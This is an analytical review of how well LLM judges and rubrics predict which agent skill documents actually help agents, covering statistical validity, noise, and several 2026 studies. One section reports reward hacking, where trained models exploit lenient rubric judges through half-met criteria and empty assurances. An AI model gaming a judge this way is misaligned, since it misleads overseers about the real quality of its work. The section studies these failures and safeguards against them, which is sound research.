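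"Validated" is therefore a strong word. Giesler and Fabry point out that only particular conclusions from a test's scores can be valid, not the test itself. They also distinguish predictive validity from *retrospective validity*, where the outcome is already known when people take the test. The better-rates are retrospective because the agents had finished their runs before the dimensions existed. In a predictive check, the judge would apply the rubric to newly written skills and record its verdicts before any agent used the skills.

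## How much more accurate is a judge that uses the rubric?

With the validated rubric, GPT-5.4 picked the more useful skill 73.8% of the time, up from 46.4% with no criteria. Huang and colleagues gave it the same 151 pairs and had it score both skills on the three dimensions, then combine the scores into one preference. On the pairs at least 5 points apart, its accuracy rose from 15.8% to more than half.

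The improvement on these particular skills is hard to explain by chance. The judge got about 41 more pairs right than before. Even if its verdicts were perfectly correlated within each of the 18 combinations of target and domain, the 95% interval for the new accuracy would be about 53% to 94%.

Most of the improvement came from pairs with smaller gaps. If the group with the widest gaps had 19 pairs, correcting every mistake there would add only 16 right answers. At least 25 more must then have come from the pairs with smaller gaps, where accuracy rose from about 51% to somewhere between 70% and 77%.

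The reported 73.8% isn't a whole number of pairs out of 151, since 111 would be 73.5% and 112 would be 74.2%. Ties probably explain this, because two skills can easily get the same total on three dimensions. The figure could be 111.5 out of 151, with half credit for a tie, or 110 out of 149, with two ties left out. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they treated ties. If they left out many, the rubric is less useful than the figure suggests, because it doesn't pick a better skill in those pairs.

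### One guided judgment

The household pair is a good example because the result was close. In that pair, Gemini Pro's skill helped the agent more than GPT-5.4's did. Huang and colleagues published the judge's marks but not its reasons, so the passages below are only the likely basis for each mark.

| Dimension | Gemini Pro's skill | GPT-5.4's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mechanism encoding | Yes: an agent that looks only at the outside of a closed container will miss what is inside | Yes: a failed action usually means that an earlier step is missing |
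| Actionable specificity | Yes: find the object, pick it up, change its state, carry it, put it down | Yes: for repeated goals, fetch one item, deliver it, then fetch the next |
| High-risk action blacklist | Yes: never swap the requested object for something with a similar name | No: it lists bad patterns such as "endgame thrashing" but bans no particular action |

Gemini Pro's skill wins by three marks to two, so the verdict depends on the last row. GPT-5.4's skill also tells the agent not to treat a failed action as a cue to retry, so another reader might have given it that mark too, and the two skills would have tied.

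The combined score is more accurate than any of its parts. Each dimension alone favoured the more useful skill in about 65% of pairs. If the three dimensions' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. But the dimensions overlap, so their errors probably coincide, and a simple vote should do somewhat worse. The judge may have given more weight to large differences, or the 65% figures may count ties as failures.

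### The pairs behind the rubric

The 151 test pairs apparently include the 17 that GPT-5.4 compared when it wrote the dimensions.

Reusing the pairs can't explain much of the overall figure. Even if the guided judge got all 17 right, it still got about 70.5% of the other 134 right. Reuse could affect the result for the widest gaps much more. If the 17 were the widest pairs in the three domains, they make up nearly all of that group, and getting a majority of it right is weak evidence of how the judge would do on new skills. If they were instead the best and worst skill for each combination of target and domain, at most six of them belong to the widest group.

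Repeated skills are a bigger problem than repeated pairs. In the best-and-worst case, GPT-5.4 had read two of the five skills in almost every combination while writing the rubric, so only about 40 to 45 of the 151 pairs would contain two skills it had not read. The 70.5% is therefore not a clean estimate of accuracy on new skills either.

However, a rubric of three short criteria can overfit the 151 results only in limited ways. The criteria don't mention specific subjects such as spreadsheets, kitchens or software bugs. A statistical model with hundreds of adjustable weights could fit these pairs perfectly and fail on the next set.

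The rubric might, for example, have worked by biasing the judge against GPT-written skills. As with the better-rates, that bias could explain the majority on the widest gaps but not the 73.8% overall.

### How much room was left?

The noise formula gives the judge's true accuracy for each level of reliability in the answer key:

| Share of pairs the key has in the right order | True accuracy implied by a score of 73.8% |
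|---|---|
| 73.8% | 100% |
| 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 100% | 74% |

The earlier estimate from the spread of gains put the key's reliability at about 70%. The guided judge's accuracy in the first row is higher than that. If both figures are taken literally, the guided judge did better than a perfect judge should.

The estimated ceiling could easily be a few points too low, in which case the judge is close to the true ceiling. The score could also be luck. A perfect judge with an expected score of 70% would reach 73.8% or more about 15% of the time if the pairs were independent, and they aren't, which makes such a score more likely. A more worrying possibility is that the rubric partly fits the noise. Some skills won because of lucky test runs, and GPT-5.4 had to find reasons for those wins too. The same wins then counted as correct answers when the judge using the rubric was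 scored.

Rerunning the agents with the existing skills would help separate these explanations. The random variation would be different in the new runs, so any accuracy that came from fitting the random variation in the original runs would disappear.

### What a fair test would look like

Huang and colleagues report no accuracy for a judge that uses the plausibility rubric, which is the most important missing comparison. The original prompt asked only for a choice, so some of the improvement may come from having to examine each skill before choosing, whatever the criteria. They also report no results for another judge model or for a domain that wasn't used to build the rubric.

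Testing the judge on SEAL-0 (web search) and BFCL-v4 (software function calls) could fill part of this gap without running any agents. The judge test probably didn't include these benchmarks, but their skills already have measured gains. They provide 108 pairs of skills whose gains differ by more than 0.5 points, including 35 pairs that differ by at least 5 points. Testing the judge with no rubric, the plausibility rubric and the validated rubric would take 2,916 model calls, with nine votes per pair for each condition.

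These two domains would also help with the question of authorship, because the GPT-written skill was better in 43 of the 66 pairs that compared one with a skill from another model family. A judge that always preferred GPT-written skills would score about 59% in these domains, and one that always rejected them would score about 41%. If GPT-5.4 did well there without the rubric and worse with it, authorship would be a likely explanation for both of its earlier results.

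A stronger test would use new skills:

- The researchers fix the rubric, the prompt and the rule for ties before any agent uses the skills.
- The skills come from domains that played no part in the rubric, and some come from other model families, such as Claude.
- One set of agent runs decides which pairs are far enough apart to include, and a separate set decides which skill won. Otherwise, the test would favour pairs that look far apart by luck.
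- The judge sees each pair with no rubric, with the plausibility rubric and with the validated rubric.

If the rubric's true accuracy on new pairs were 65%, a test with about 85 independent pairs would distinguish it from guessing four times out of five. Taking one pair from each combination of target and domain would avoid most of the overlap, but with six targets that would require about 15 domains. The agents would also need more than three runs per skill, because noise in the key could otherwise hide a real improvement.

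Another useful test would be to reverse the criteria, so that the judge should prefer the skill with vaguer steps and no explanation of failures. A judge that applies the rubric would then change most of its verdicts. But Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges often fail to change their decisions when researchers reverse either the criterion or the answer. They could also partly predict judges' scores from the rubric's text alone.

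A second judge model would be useful, but its agreement with the first would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave the same criteria to three language models from different companies and to two classifiers that return only probabilities. On graded criteria, such as essay scores, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When one of the classifiers made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The companies' larger models repeated the errors. A second judge might therefore have the same 73.8% accuracy and make most of the same mistakes.

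### Do rubrics help judges in general?

How much a rubric improves a judge's accuracy depends heavily on where the criteria come from. Kevin and colleagues at Nvidia used ten criteria that no one had checked against results, and these did not predict how much a skill helped. Research on judging ordinary answers has found similar results with much larger samples.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges on two collections of answer pairs. The first was 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, where one answer in each pair is correct. The second was PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs labelled with people's preferences. Without a rubric, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 55.6%. It fell to 42.9% when GPT-4o wrote a rubric from the question alone, but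 rose to 66.8% when GPT-4o saw eight sample answers before writing the rubric. On PPE, even rubrics written after seeing sample answers left GPT-4o slightly less accurate than it was without a rubric.

Their own method refines the criteria further. If more than two of the eight sample answers meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet can't separate them. The method then drops criteria that duplicate others or favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and gives less weight to criteria whose scores tend to move together. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%.

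Accuracy depended heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. It was 73.3% with samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 60.3% with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Shen and colleagues suggest that strong answers are more useful because they show which criteria are too coarse.

Ties may partly explain how a rubric could push a judge's accuracy below 50%. If both answers meet every broad criterion and a tie counts as a miss, accuracy can fall below chance without the judge preferring wrong answers. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found many such ties when judges applied general criteria to health advice. Criteria that physicians had written for the specific question worked better, but the bad answers were probably easy to spot because a model had produced them by following criteria for unrelated questions.

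*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers cases closer to the problem with skills. Its 1,147 pairs of answers are hard to judge, many of them because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a short list of yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers. The judges' accuracy rose from 39–57% with no rubric to 73–85% with the experts' checks. Rubrics that the judges wrote themselves raised accuracy much less, and writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

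The models' criteria often missed the point of the question. One user asked for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The experts' checks rewarded an answer that acknowledged this and handled a defined subset of queries. The model's rubric required a particular software library and a complete solution, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything.

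Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used the method closest to that of Huang and colleagues. Over some 36,600 examples, they showed a model pairs of answers with known preferences and asked which criterion would tell the two apart. They learned a weight for each criterion and added new criteria for the pairs that the rubric still got wrong. For each new question, the system selects six criteria before the judge sees any answers. They tested the system on RubricBench, a separate collection.

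| Judge | Test | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 73.3% (refined) |
| GPT-4o | PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 73.7% (refined) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 64.8% (refined) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 70.9% (refined) |
| GPT-5.1 | RubricBench | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% (experts) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | RubricBench | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% (experts) |
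| GPT-OSS-120B | RubricBench | 55.2% | 59.0% | 82.8% (learned from pairs) |
| GPT-5.4 | RubricBench | 61.1% | 60.3% | not tested |

The last row is the most relevant because it tests GPT-5.4, the judge that Huang and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate when it scored answers against its own criteria. This suggests that the plausibility rubric might not have improved its choices between skills much either, and that most of the improvement came from the content of the validated rubric. The evidence is indirect, since judging answers to questions is a different task from choosing between skills.

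The test of the learned rubric is also not fully independent of its training data. The training examples came from HelpSteer3, a collection that also supplied some of the pairs in RubricBench. The researchers removed the roughly 5% of training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the test, but similar questions and answers from the same source could remain.

All of these tests use a correct answer or a person's preference as the standard, and the judge can in principle find everything it needs in the answer itself. A skill's usefulness depends partly on what another agent does with it, so gains of 20 points or more in judging answers may not carry over to judging skills.

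The results also don't show that criteria must come from measured outcomes. The experts who wrote RubricBench's checks saw no answers or results, but their checks worked about as well as the criteria learned from thousands of pairs. They had a good idea of what each question required. Someone who edits spreadsheets with Python every day might write an equally good rubric for spreadsheet skills, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

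Judges still make errors when they apply a good rubric. In one RubricBench case, the checks required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this check, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues found that judges often treat a firm requirement as one consideration among several. A judge of skills could make the same mistake with a dangerous instruction. Using a fixed formula to combine the marks would be a simple safeguard.

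### Looking for critical failures

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) instead checked everyday instructions for *critical failures*, which are flaws serious enough to prevent the goal or make the steps unusable. They extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages, asked models to write steps for the same goals, and had a judge compare the models' steps with the originals. One model's instructions for selling a share of an apartment left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer. Another's recipe for glazed nuts omitted the cooking times.

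On 200 examples, five judge models agreed with the majority of three human annotators 76.5% to 83.0% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so the best judge came close to human performance.

The annotators needed a lot of preparation to reach that level. In early trials, some marked any difference from the original as critical, while others missed obvious failures because the text read smoothly. Chang and colleagues rewrote the training material, added examples and selected the three people who understood the task best. The annotators' agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 to 0.59. The failures missed in the early trials are some of the only direct evidence here that fluent instructions can also mislead human readers.

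This method leaves less room for taste than asking which text is better, because the judge has a reference to compare with and a narrow question to answer. When Chang and colleagues scored the same outputs with GPT, Gemini and Claude judges, the ranking of the models stayed the same, and there was no sign that judges favoured models from their own family. *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand procedures, uses much the same definition of a critical failure.

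But the judge is still checked against a person's reading of the text. Nobody tested the procedures by selling the apartment or cooking the nuts, and Chang and colleagues warn that where safety matters, their score can't replace carrying out the steps. The method also needs a procedure for the same goal that is already known to be reliable, which someone choosing between newly written skills may not have. A skill can also be free of critical failures and still add nothing to what the agent already does.

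### Scoring skills from a model's activations

*SkillEval* assesses seven qualities. It checks file format with fixed rules and scores the other six from a model's internal activations instead of asking the model for a verdict. Those six are clear conditions for use, agreement between description and content, technical detail, a complete workflow, explicit inputs and outputs, and awareness of failures. Technical detail and failure awareness closely resemble two of the three dimensions in the validated rubric.

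For each document, the activations at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, usually averaged over the relevant part of the text, give a long list of numbers, h. The direction for each quality, b, comes from pairs of strong and weak documents:

b = average of (h of strong document − h of weak document), scaled to length 1

The score of a new skill combines this direction with the skill's own h:

score = h · b

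Before averaging, the method removes the part of each difference that correlates with document length. It then applies a standard rescaling to the scores so that the qualities are comparable. Repeated runs on the same document give exactly the same score, which isn't true of most LLM judges.

On 518 documents kept out of training, SkillEval ranked strong documents above weak ones 87% of the time, compared with 64% for a predictor based on 61 features of the document's structure. The comparison didn't include an LLM judge, so it is unknown whether reading a model's activations, as SkillEval does, works better than asking the same model for its opinion, with or without a rubric.

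More importantly, measured gain has a correlation of about 0.78 with each of five quality scores. The paper does not report how many skills these correlations cover. Each pass rate comes from only three runs, so on a pass-or-fail task the measured gain can change only in steps of 33 points. A correlation this high is hard to reach with such rough measurements unless the true differences between the skills are very large.

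Deliberately weakened skills would create large differences. To make them, the researchers replaced exact commands with general descriptions, removed warnings, put steps in the wrong order, or swapped one skill's body for another's. Other weak examples came from public collections or from a model asked to write a bad document. The plots of score against gain include both strong and weak skills.

To see how much of the correlation this mixture could produce, suppose half the skills were strong and half weak, and the score had no connection with gain within either group. The overall correlation would then be the correlation between score and group multiplied by the correlation between group and gain. On the held-out documents, the correlation between score and group is about 0.68 for agreement between description and content, and about 0.38 for a complete workflow. Even if every strong skill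 helped and every weak one failed, the mixture would produce correlations of at most about 0.68 and 0.38.

So the weakened skills don't fully explain a correlation of 0.78, unless the ones that agents tried were much worse than those in the held-out set. The calculation also makes the nearly identical correlations look even stranger. Scores for technical detail separate strong from weak documents almost perfectly, while scores for workflow do so only 70% of the time, yet both have practically the same correlation with gain. Something common to all five scores must be responsible, such as a few skills with extreme results in a small sample. A prediction that used all the scores together had a lower correlation, 0.716, which could also result from having few examples.

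Reporting the correlation for the strong skills alone, along with the number of skills, would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, it isn't fair to compare SkillEval's result with Huang and colleagues' 73.8%.

In SkillCT, Sun and colleagues also predict a skill's quality without running it, by finding similar skills among 4,098 that they have already assessed. Their predictions agree closely with the full assessment, but that assessment measures things like conciseness and whether an agent's plan stays the same when a request is reworded, so the agreement doesn't show that a skill helps an agent finish a task.

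SkillEval's final experiment used the scores to improve skills. The researchers took tasks from SkillsBench that award partial credit and tested three versions of each skill:

| Version of the skill | Agent's average score |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 18.6% |
| A language model revises it without the SkillEval scores | 38.3% |
| A language model revises it with the SkillEval scores | 48.1% |

Of the 29.5-point improvement, 19.7 points came from revision without any scores and 9.8 came from adding the scores. The paper gives neither a margin of error nor the number of tasks. Failure awareness rose the most in the guided revisions, from 0.91 to 1.42 on the rescaled measure, while technical detail barely changed.

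It is also unclear whether the scores themselves led to the better revision. The model with the scores also had a list of qualities to work on, and the list alone might have been enough. Giving the other model the same list with no scores, or with scores from a different skill, would separate the two effects.

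## Do procedures written to the rubric work better?

If the validated rubric describes what makes a skill useful, a model that follows it should write better skills. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding the rubric's three dimensions to the extractor's instructions. They call the rubric used this way a *meta-skill*. For comparison, the extractor also wrote skills with no guidance and with the plausibility rubric, the criteria GPT-5.4 had listed without seeing any results. Three targets then used the skills in three domains. The first two columns of figures are the share of test tasks completed, and the last two are changes from the unguided skill in percentage points.

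| Domain | Target | No skill | Unguided skill | Plausibility rubric | Validated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 68.66% | 75.12% | −0.99 | +1.00 |
| ALFWorld | Gemini Pro | 87.56% | 88.31% | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-35B | 57.21% | 53.73% | −0.23 | +0.38 |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 | 37.17% | 46.17% | −6.00 | +2.33 |
| SpreadsheetBench | Gemini Pro | 37.50% | 33.17% | +1.16 | +3.58 |
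| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen-35B | 23.83% | 29.33% | +2.16 | +3.69 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 68.40% | 69.72% | −1.08 | +0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini Pro | 66.53% | 69.33% | +1.63 | +1.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen-35B | 52.92% | 55.00% | −1.49 | +0.87 |

The validated rubric improved all nine scores, by 1.55 points on average. The plausibility rubric lowered six of the nine and reduced the average by 0.59 points. The average fell only because of a 6-point drop for GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench. Without that result, the average change is +0.08 points, so the plausibility rubric probably made little difference overall.

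The validated rubric's effect is more consistent, but it is small. If the guidance did nothing, each guided skill would have an even chance of beating the unguided one, and the chance of all nine doing so would be 1 in 512. The real chance is somewhat higher, because targets in the same domain attempted the same tasks. But the individual gains are mostly within the noise. With a standard error of about 2 points per comparison, a rubric that added 1.55 points everywhere would have only about a 1 in 9 chance of showing gains in all nine comparisons. Qwen-35B's gain in ALFWorld amounts to one or two extra successes in 402 attempts. The three spreadsheet results account for more than two thirds of the total gain, and the other six average 0.7 points.

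Qwen-35B still did worse with its guided skill than with no skill, completing 54.11% of the ALFWorld tasks instead of 57.21%. Gemini Pro's guided spreadsheet score of 36.75% is below the no-skill score in the table but slightly above the 35.83% reported for no skill in the main experiment. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the two no-skill scores differ. They conclude that the meta-skill substantially reduces negative transfer, but only two of the nine unguided skills were harmful, and at least one of those two stayed harmful with guidance.

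The unguided scores match those of GPT-5.4-mini's skills in the main experiment, so Huang and colleagues apparently tested the meta-skill with only that extractor. Switching to Gemini Flash-Lite would have helped about as much as adding the meta-skill. Compared with the no-skill scores from the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's skills raised performance by an average of 2.4 points without the meta-skill and 4.0 with it. Flash-Lite's unguided skills raised it by 4.3 points on the same nine combinations. Huang and colleagues recommend the meta-skill for any extractor, but whether it would improve Flash-Lite's skills is unknown.

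### A conflict in the instructions

Some of the improvement may have come from cancelling a bad instruction, which would make the rubric look more useful than it is. The extractor's original instructions were to leave out task-specific details, including API calls (commands one program sends to another). The validated rubric calls for nearly the opposite, step-level instructions that name the domain's objects and tools.

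Huang and colleagues added the rubric to the instructions for reading each log and for writing the final skill, but not to the instructions for merging patterns between those two steps. When merging, the extractor still had to "raise the abstraction level", so it may have removed some of the details it had collected to meet the rubric.

The plausibility rubric is a useful control because it shows that adding just any list of quality criteria isn't enough. But one of its criteria is generality, which the original instructions also encourage. A better control would delete the ban on specific details and add no rubric. If skills extracted this way did as well as the guided ones, it would be enough to stop asking for abstraction, and anyone whose extraction prompt already asks for concrete detail might gain little from the meta-skill.

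### Rewriting the rubric as results come in

Huang and colleagues wrote their rubric once and then left it alone. Kang and Wen (2026), in *SkillLift*, keep changing theirs. (The name is unrelated to Nvidia's Skill Lift measure.) Their method improves a skill for one task at a time, and the same language model acts as agent, writer and judge:

1. The model reads the task and a log of an attempt with the starting skill, then writes 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Each merit is worth 1 to 5 points and each flaw −1 to −5.
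2. It writes three new versions of the current best skill, each with a different kind of improvement in mind. It then scores and revises each version up to twice, keeping a revision only if the rubric score doesn't fall. The agent doesn't run during this step.
3. The agent attempts the task with each of the three versions. The previous best skill already has a result, so there are now four skills to rank.
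4. If the rubric ranks the four skills differently from the results, the model rewrites the rubric, up to twice.
5. The skill with the best result becomes the starting point for the next round. The process ends after three rounds, or earlier if a skill passes at least 90% of its attempts.

The rubric score puts the points on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (points earned − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

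Suppose a rubric has merits worth 5 and 3 points and a flaw worth −2. The highest possible total is 8 and the lowest is −2. A skill with the 5-point merit and the flaw earns 3 points, so its score is (3 + 2) / 10, or 0.5.

To compare the rankings, Kang and Wen use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Four skills form six pairs, so getting four right and two wrong gives a τ of (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If the measured order from best to worst is A, B, C, D, three possible rubric rankings give:

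| Rubric's order | Pairs right | Pairs wrong | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| A, B, D, C | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Kang and Wen require τ to be at least 0.9, so with four skills, every pair must be in the right order. If two skills have the same measured result, their pair adds nothing to the total under the published formula. τ can then be at most 0.83, so no rubric can meet the requirement.

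A perfect match is also weaker evidence than it seems. A random ranking of four skills has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, and the model is given the correct order before it rewrites the rubric. A more informative measure would be how often the rewritten rubric correctly ranks the next round's skills before the model is given their results, but Kang and Wen don't report this.

They do report what happens when the model never rewrites the rubric. These are average scores on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench:

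| Agent model | No skill | Human-written skill | SkillLift, fixed rubric | SkillLift, revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 65.5% | 74.3% |

Revising the rubric added 20.0, 15.3 and 8.8 points. With a fixed rubric, two of the three models barely beat the human-written skills. This fits the earlier finding that a model's own judgment of skills is a poor guide, even though here the model wrote its criteria for a specific task and was given an attempt at it.

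Matching the order of the results also worked 2.7 to 5.3 points better than predicting the exact scores. On a second benchmark, WildClawBench, the gains were largest where a program could check the answer. GLM-5.1's score rose by 34.1 points on search tasks but only 3.1 on creative ones.

### A scheduling task

Kang and Wen's main example is a SkillsBench task to plan 515 trips for 32 paratransit vehicles, which carry passengers who can't use ordinary public transport. The starting skill scored 0 because it never checked the plan by going through each vehicle's stops in sequence. The first rubric covered the data format, forbidden routes and drop-off times, and every skill written to it also scored 0.

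The model then replaced these criteria with deeper ones, which required the skill to track the number of passengers from stop to stop, check each trip against the limits on capacity, route and time, and reject inconsistent routes before reporting a plan. A skill revised to meet the new criteria scored 1.0, the maximum.

This is a good example of an unhelpful rubric becoming helpful, but the ranking can't have been the reason, because all the skills had tied at 0 and there was no order to match. In their published instructions, Kang and Wen tell the model to leave the rubric alone when the results don't differ and never to remove a positive criterion, though their main text allows removal. The model probably learned what was missing through feedback on the failed attempts, which the method can also supply.

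### Choosing the winner on the same task

SkillLift chooses as its final skill the one with the best results on the same task that the scores come from, so part of its advantage over human-written skills may be luck. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, whichever skill it uses. SkillLift can try up to ten skills, the original and three in each of three rounds. If the agent attempts the task three times with each skill, there is a 74% chance that it passes all three attempts with at least one of them. The best of the ten would score about 91% on average, even though all ten are equally good.

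Most tasks are less random than this, and other results suggest that luck plays a smaller part. Kang and Wen ran the final skill for one software task three more times, and it passed every time. The version with a fixed rubric presumably also kept its best skill, but with two of the models it beat the human-written skills by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. Luck in choosing the best skill is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 15 to 20 points that revising the rubric added for those models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, the fixed-rubric version was already 15.4 points ahead of the human-written skills, and some of that lead could be luck.

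The larger limitation is that these scores come from tasks that were used in writing the skills. Huang and colleagues measured downstream utility on separate tasks. SkillLift's scheduling skill may work for any set of trips or only for those 515.

### When the rubric becomes the target

The three validated dimensions predicted usefulness among skills that extractors had written without seeing those dimensions. If one of those skills forbade an action, the extractor had probably found that action causing trouble in the logs. An extractor told to include prohibitions may add them even when the logs don't justify any, and the judge may give them the same score. The more an extractor tries to raise its score, the less reliably that score can predict usefulness.

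In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in model training. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, rewarding it for each rubric criterion a judge marked as met. Three stronger models then checked the judge's marks.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly earned marks early in training and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that wasn't in the answer.

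A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, and its error rate didn't grow during training. But the rubrics still left things out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a related problem in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They found that as a model's total rubric score rises, its scores on some parts of the rubric systematically fall. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports another, which is that judges can give high marks to empty assurances even when the required content is missing. In a skill, the equivalent might be "check the output thoroughly for errors" without a description of what the errors look like.

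Adding up points has another weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting several easy criteria can compensate for missing a critical one. SkillLift's formula allows this. If a rubric has one merit worth 5 points and nine worth 4 each, a skill that misses only the most important one scores 36/41, or about 0.88, which is above the 0.85 at which SkillLift stops revising. An easy fix would be to make the critical criterion a condition for passing.

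All of these studies except Kang and Wen's concern ordinary answers, and many involve long training runs. The meta-skill optimizes against its rubric much less, because the extractor receives the criteria but never a score. SkillLift optimizes more than the meta-skill does, but only for two revisions before the agent runs again.

In preliminary tests reported in *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) used an automatic optimiser to improve a skill for one software project, guided by a score for the document alone. One score, which counted verifiable facts about the project, rose from 0.18 to 0.49 on held-out tasks. Another, for completeness and a practical tone, rose from 0.30 to 0.39.

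An agent then used each document on six tasks. It solved one task with the more complete document and two with the short generic checklist the optimiser had started from. With the fact-filled document it reportedly submitted no code changes, but the results also list two solved tasks for that document, and these two reports are hard to reconcile. Six tasks are too few to rank the documents, but there was no sign that either document's higher score had helped the agent. Nobody had checked these scores against results beforehand, so they are more like scores from the plausibility rubric than scores from the validated one.

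A skill can improve in both task performance and judge ratings. In *SkillAdam* (2026), an optimiser that accepts edits based on task results produced skills that outperformed those from a rival method, SkillOpt. A GPT-5.5 judge also rated them higher, at 3.88 versus 3.30 on a five-point scale. The optimiser didn't target the judge's score, though, so this doesn't test what happens when one does.

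### Fresh rollouts as a safeguard

Running the agent on new skills can show when a rubric has stopped working, because empty wording doesn't help the agent pass a test. If rubric scores keep rising while test results stay flat or fall, the rubric may have stopped working. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar signal in model training, with a stronger judge in place of test results. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would keep the gap between the two scores constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the judge.

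Other methods make a rubric harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the list the model works towards keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs weaknesses in the rubric before training starts. Neither method replaces testing whether the final product works.

Rollouts can also mislead if there are only a few. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, retested three optimisers that keep an edit when the agent does better on a small set of tasks. With one of the two agent models, every run had shown a gain of at least 3 points. On fresh tasks, the sixteen optimised skills from both models scored an average of 0.1 points higher than the hand-written skill they had started from. Skills from SkillAdam, one of the three optimisers, changed the score by between −7.4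 and +6.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues then simulated the selection process with candidates that were all identical to the original skill. The simulation often produced apparent gains as large as the real ones because it kept the luckiest result. An optimiser that accepts any skill beating the previous one in a single test would accept an unchanged skill 24% to 41% of the time. Requiring a second win lowered this to between 6% and 17%, but still kept 55% to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more tasks.

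Another safeguard is to mark down skills with erratic results. *Trace2Skill* (2026), a system for agents that use chip-design software, relies mainly on a cautious estimate of each skill's average:

cautious estimate = average − 1.96 × standard deviation / √(number of attempts)

A skill that averages 0.80 over three attempts, with a standard deviation of 0.30, gets 0.46. One that averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.64, so it would be chosen. But three attempts give only a rough idea of the standard deviation, so a bad skill can look steady by chance. Whichever rule a team uses to choose a skill, it needs a separate set of tasks to measure how good that skill is.

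### Judging what the agent does

A rubric is harder to satisfy with empty wording if it applies to the agent's actions instead of the skill's text. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to assess whether an agent chose the right skill from a mixed collection, followed its key steps, combined skills in the right order and made the necessary checks. A step earns credit only if the log contains evidence of it. A model revises each rubric after reading real attempts, and the system accepts a revision only if it works better on attempts the model hasn't seen.

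Zhu and colleagues used these rubrics to choose training examples for small models. Qwen3.5-9B completed 14% of the test tasks before training, 18% after training on attempts that had passed their tests, and 32% after training on attempts that had also scored at least 0.95 on the revised rubric. The test set appears to have 50 tasks, so the difference between 18% and 32% would be seven tasks. The method measures how well an agent uses a skill, not whether the skill is worth using, and an agent can follow a bad procedure faithfully.

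### Dividing effort between reading and running

Judge calls cost so little that the main question is how to use a limited number of rollouts. Kozyrev and colleagues paid an average of $0.84 per rollout on coding tasks.

A simple calculation shows how the two can work together. Suppose a team has ten skills whose true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points, about what the SpreadsheetBench results suggest once noise is removed. The judge puts 65% of pairs in the right order, and a full test takes 600 rollouts per skill (200 tasks, three times each). If both the gains and the errors are normally distributed, the expected results are:

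| Method | Rollouts | Expected gain over an average skill |
|---|---|---|
| The judge picks one skill | 0 | 2.1 points |
| The team tests three random skills and keeps the best | 1,800 | 2.3 points |
| The judge picks three, and the team tests them and keeps the best | 1,800 | 3.5 points |
| The team tests all ten and keeps the best | 6,000 | 4.2 points |

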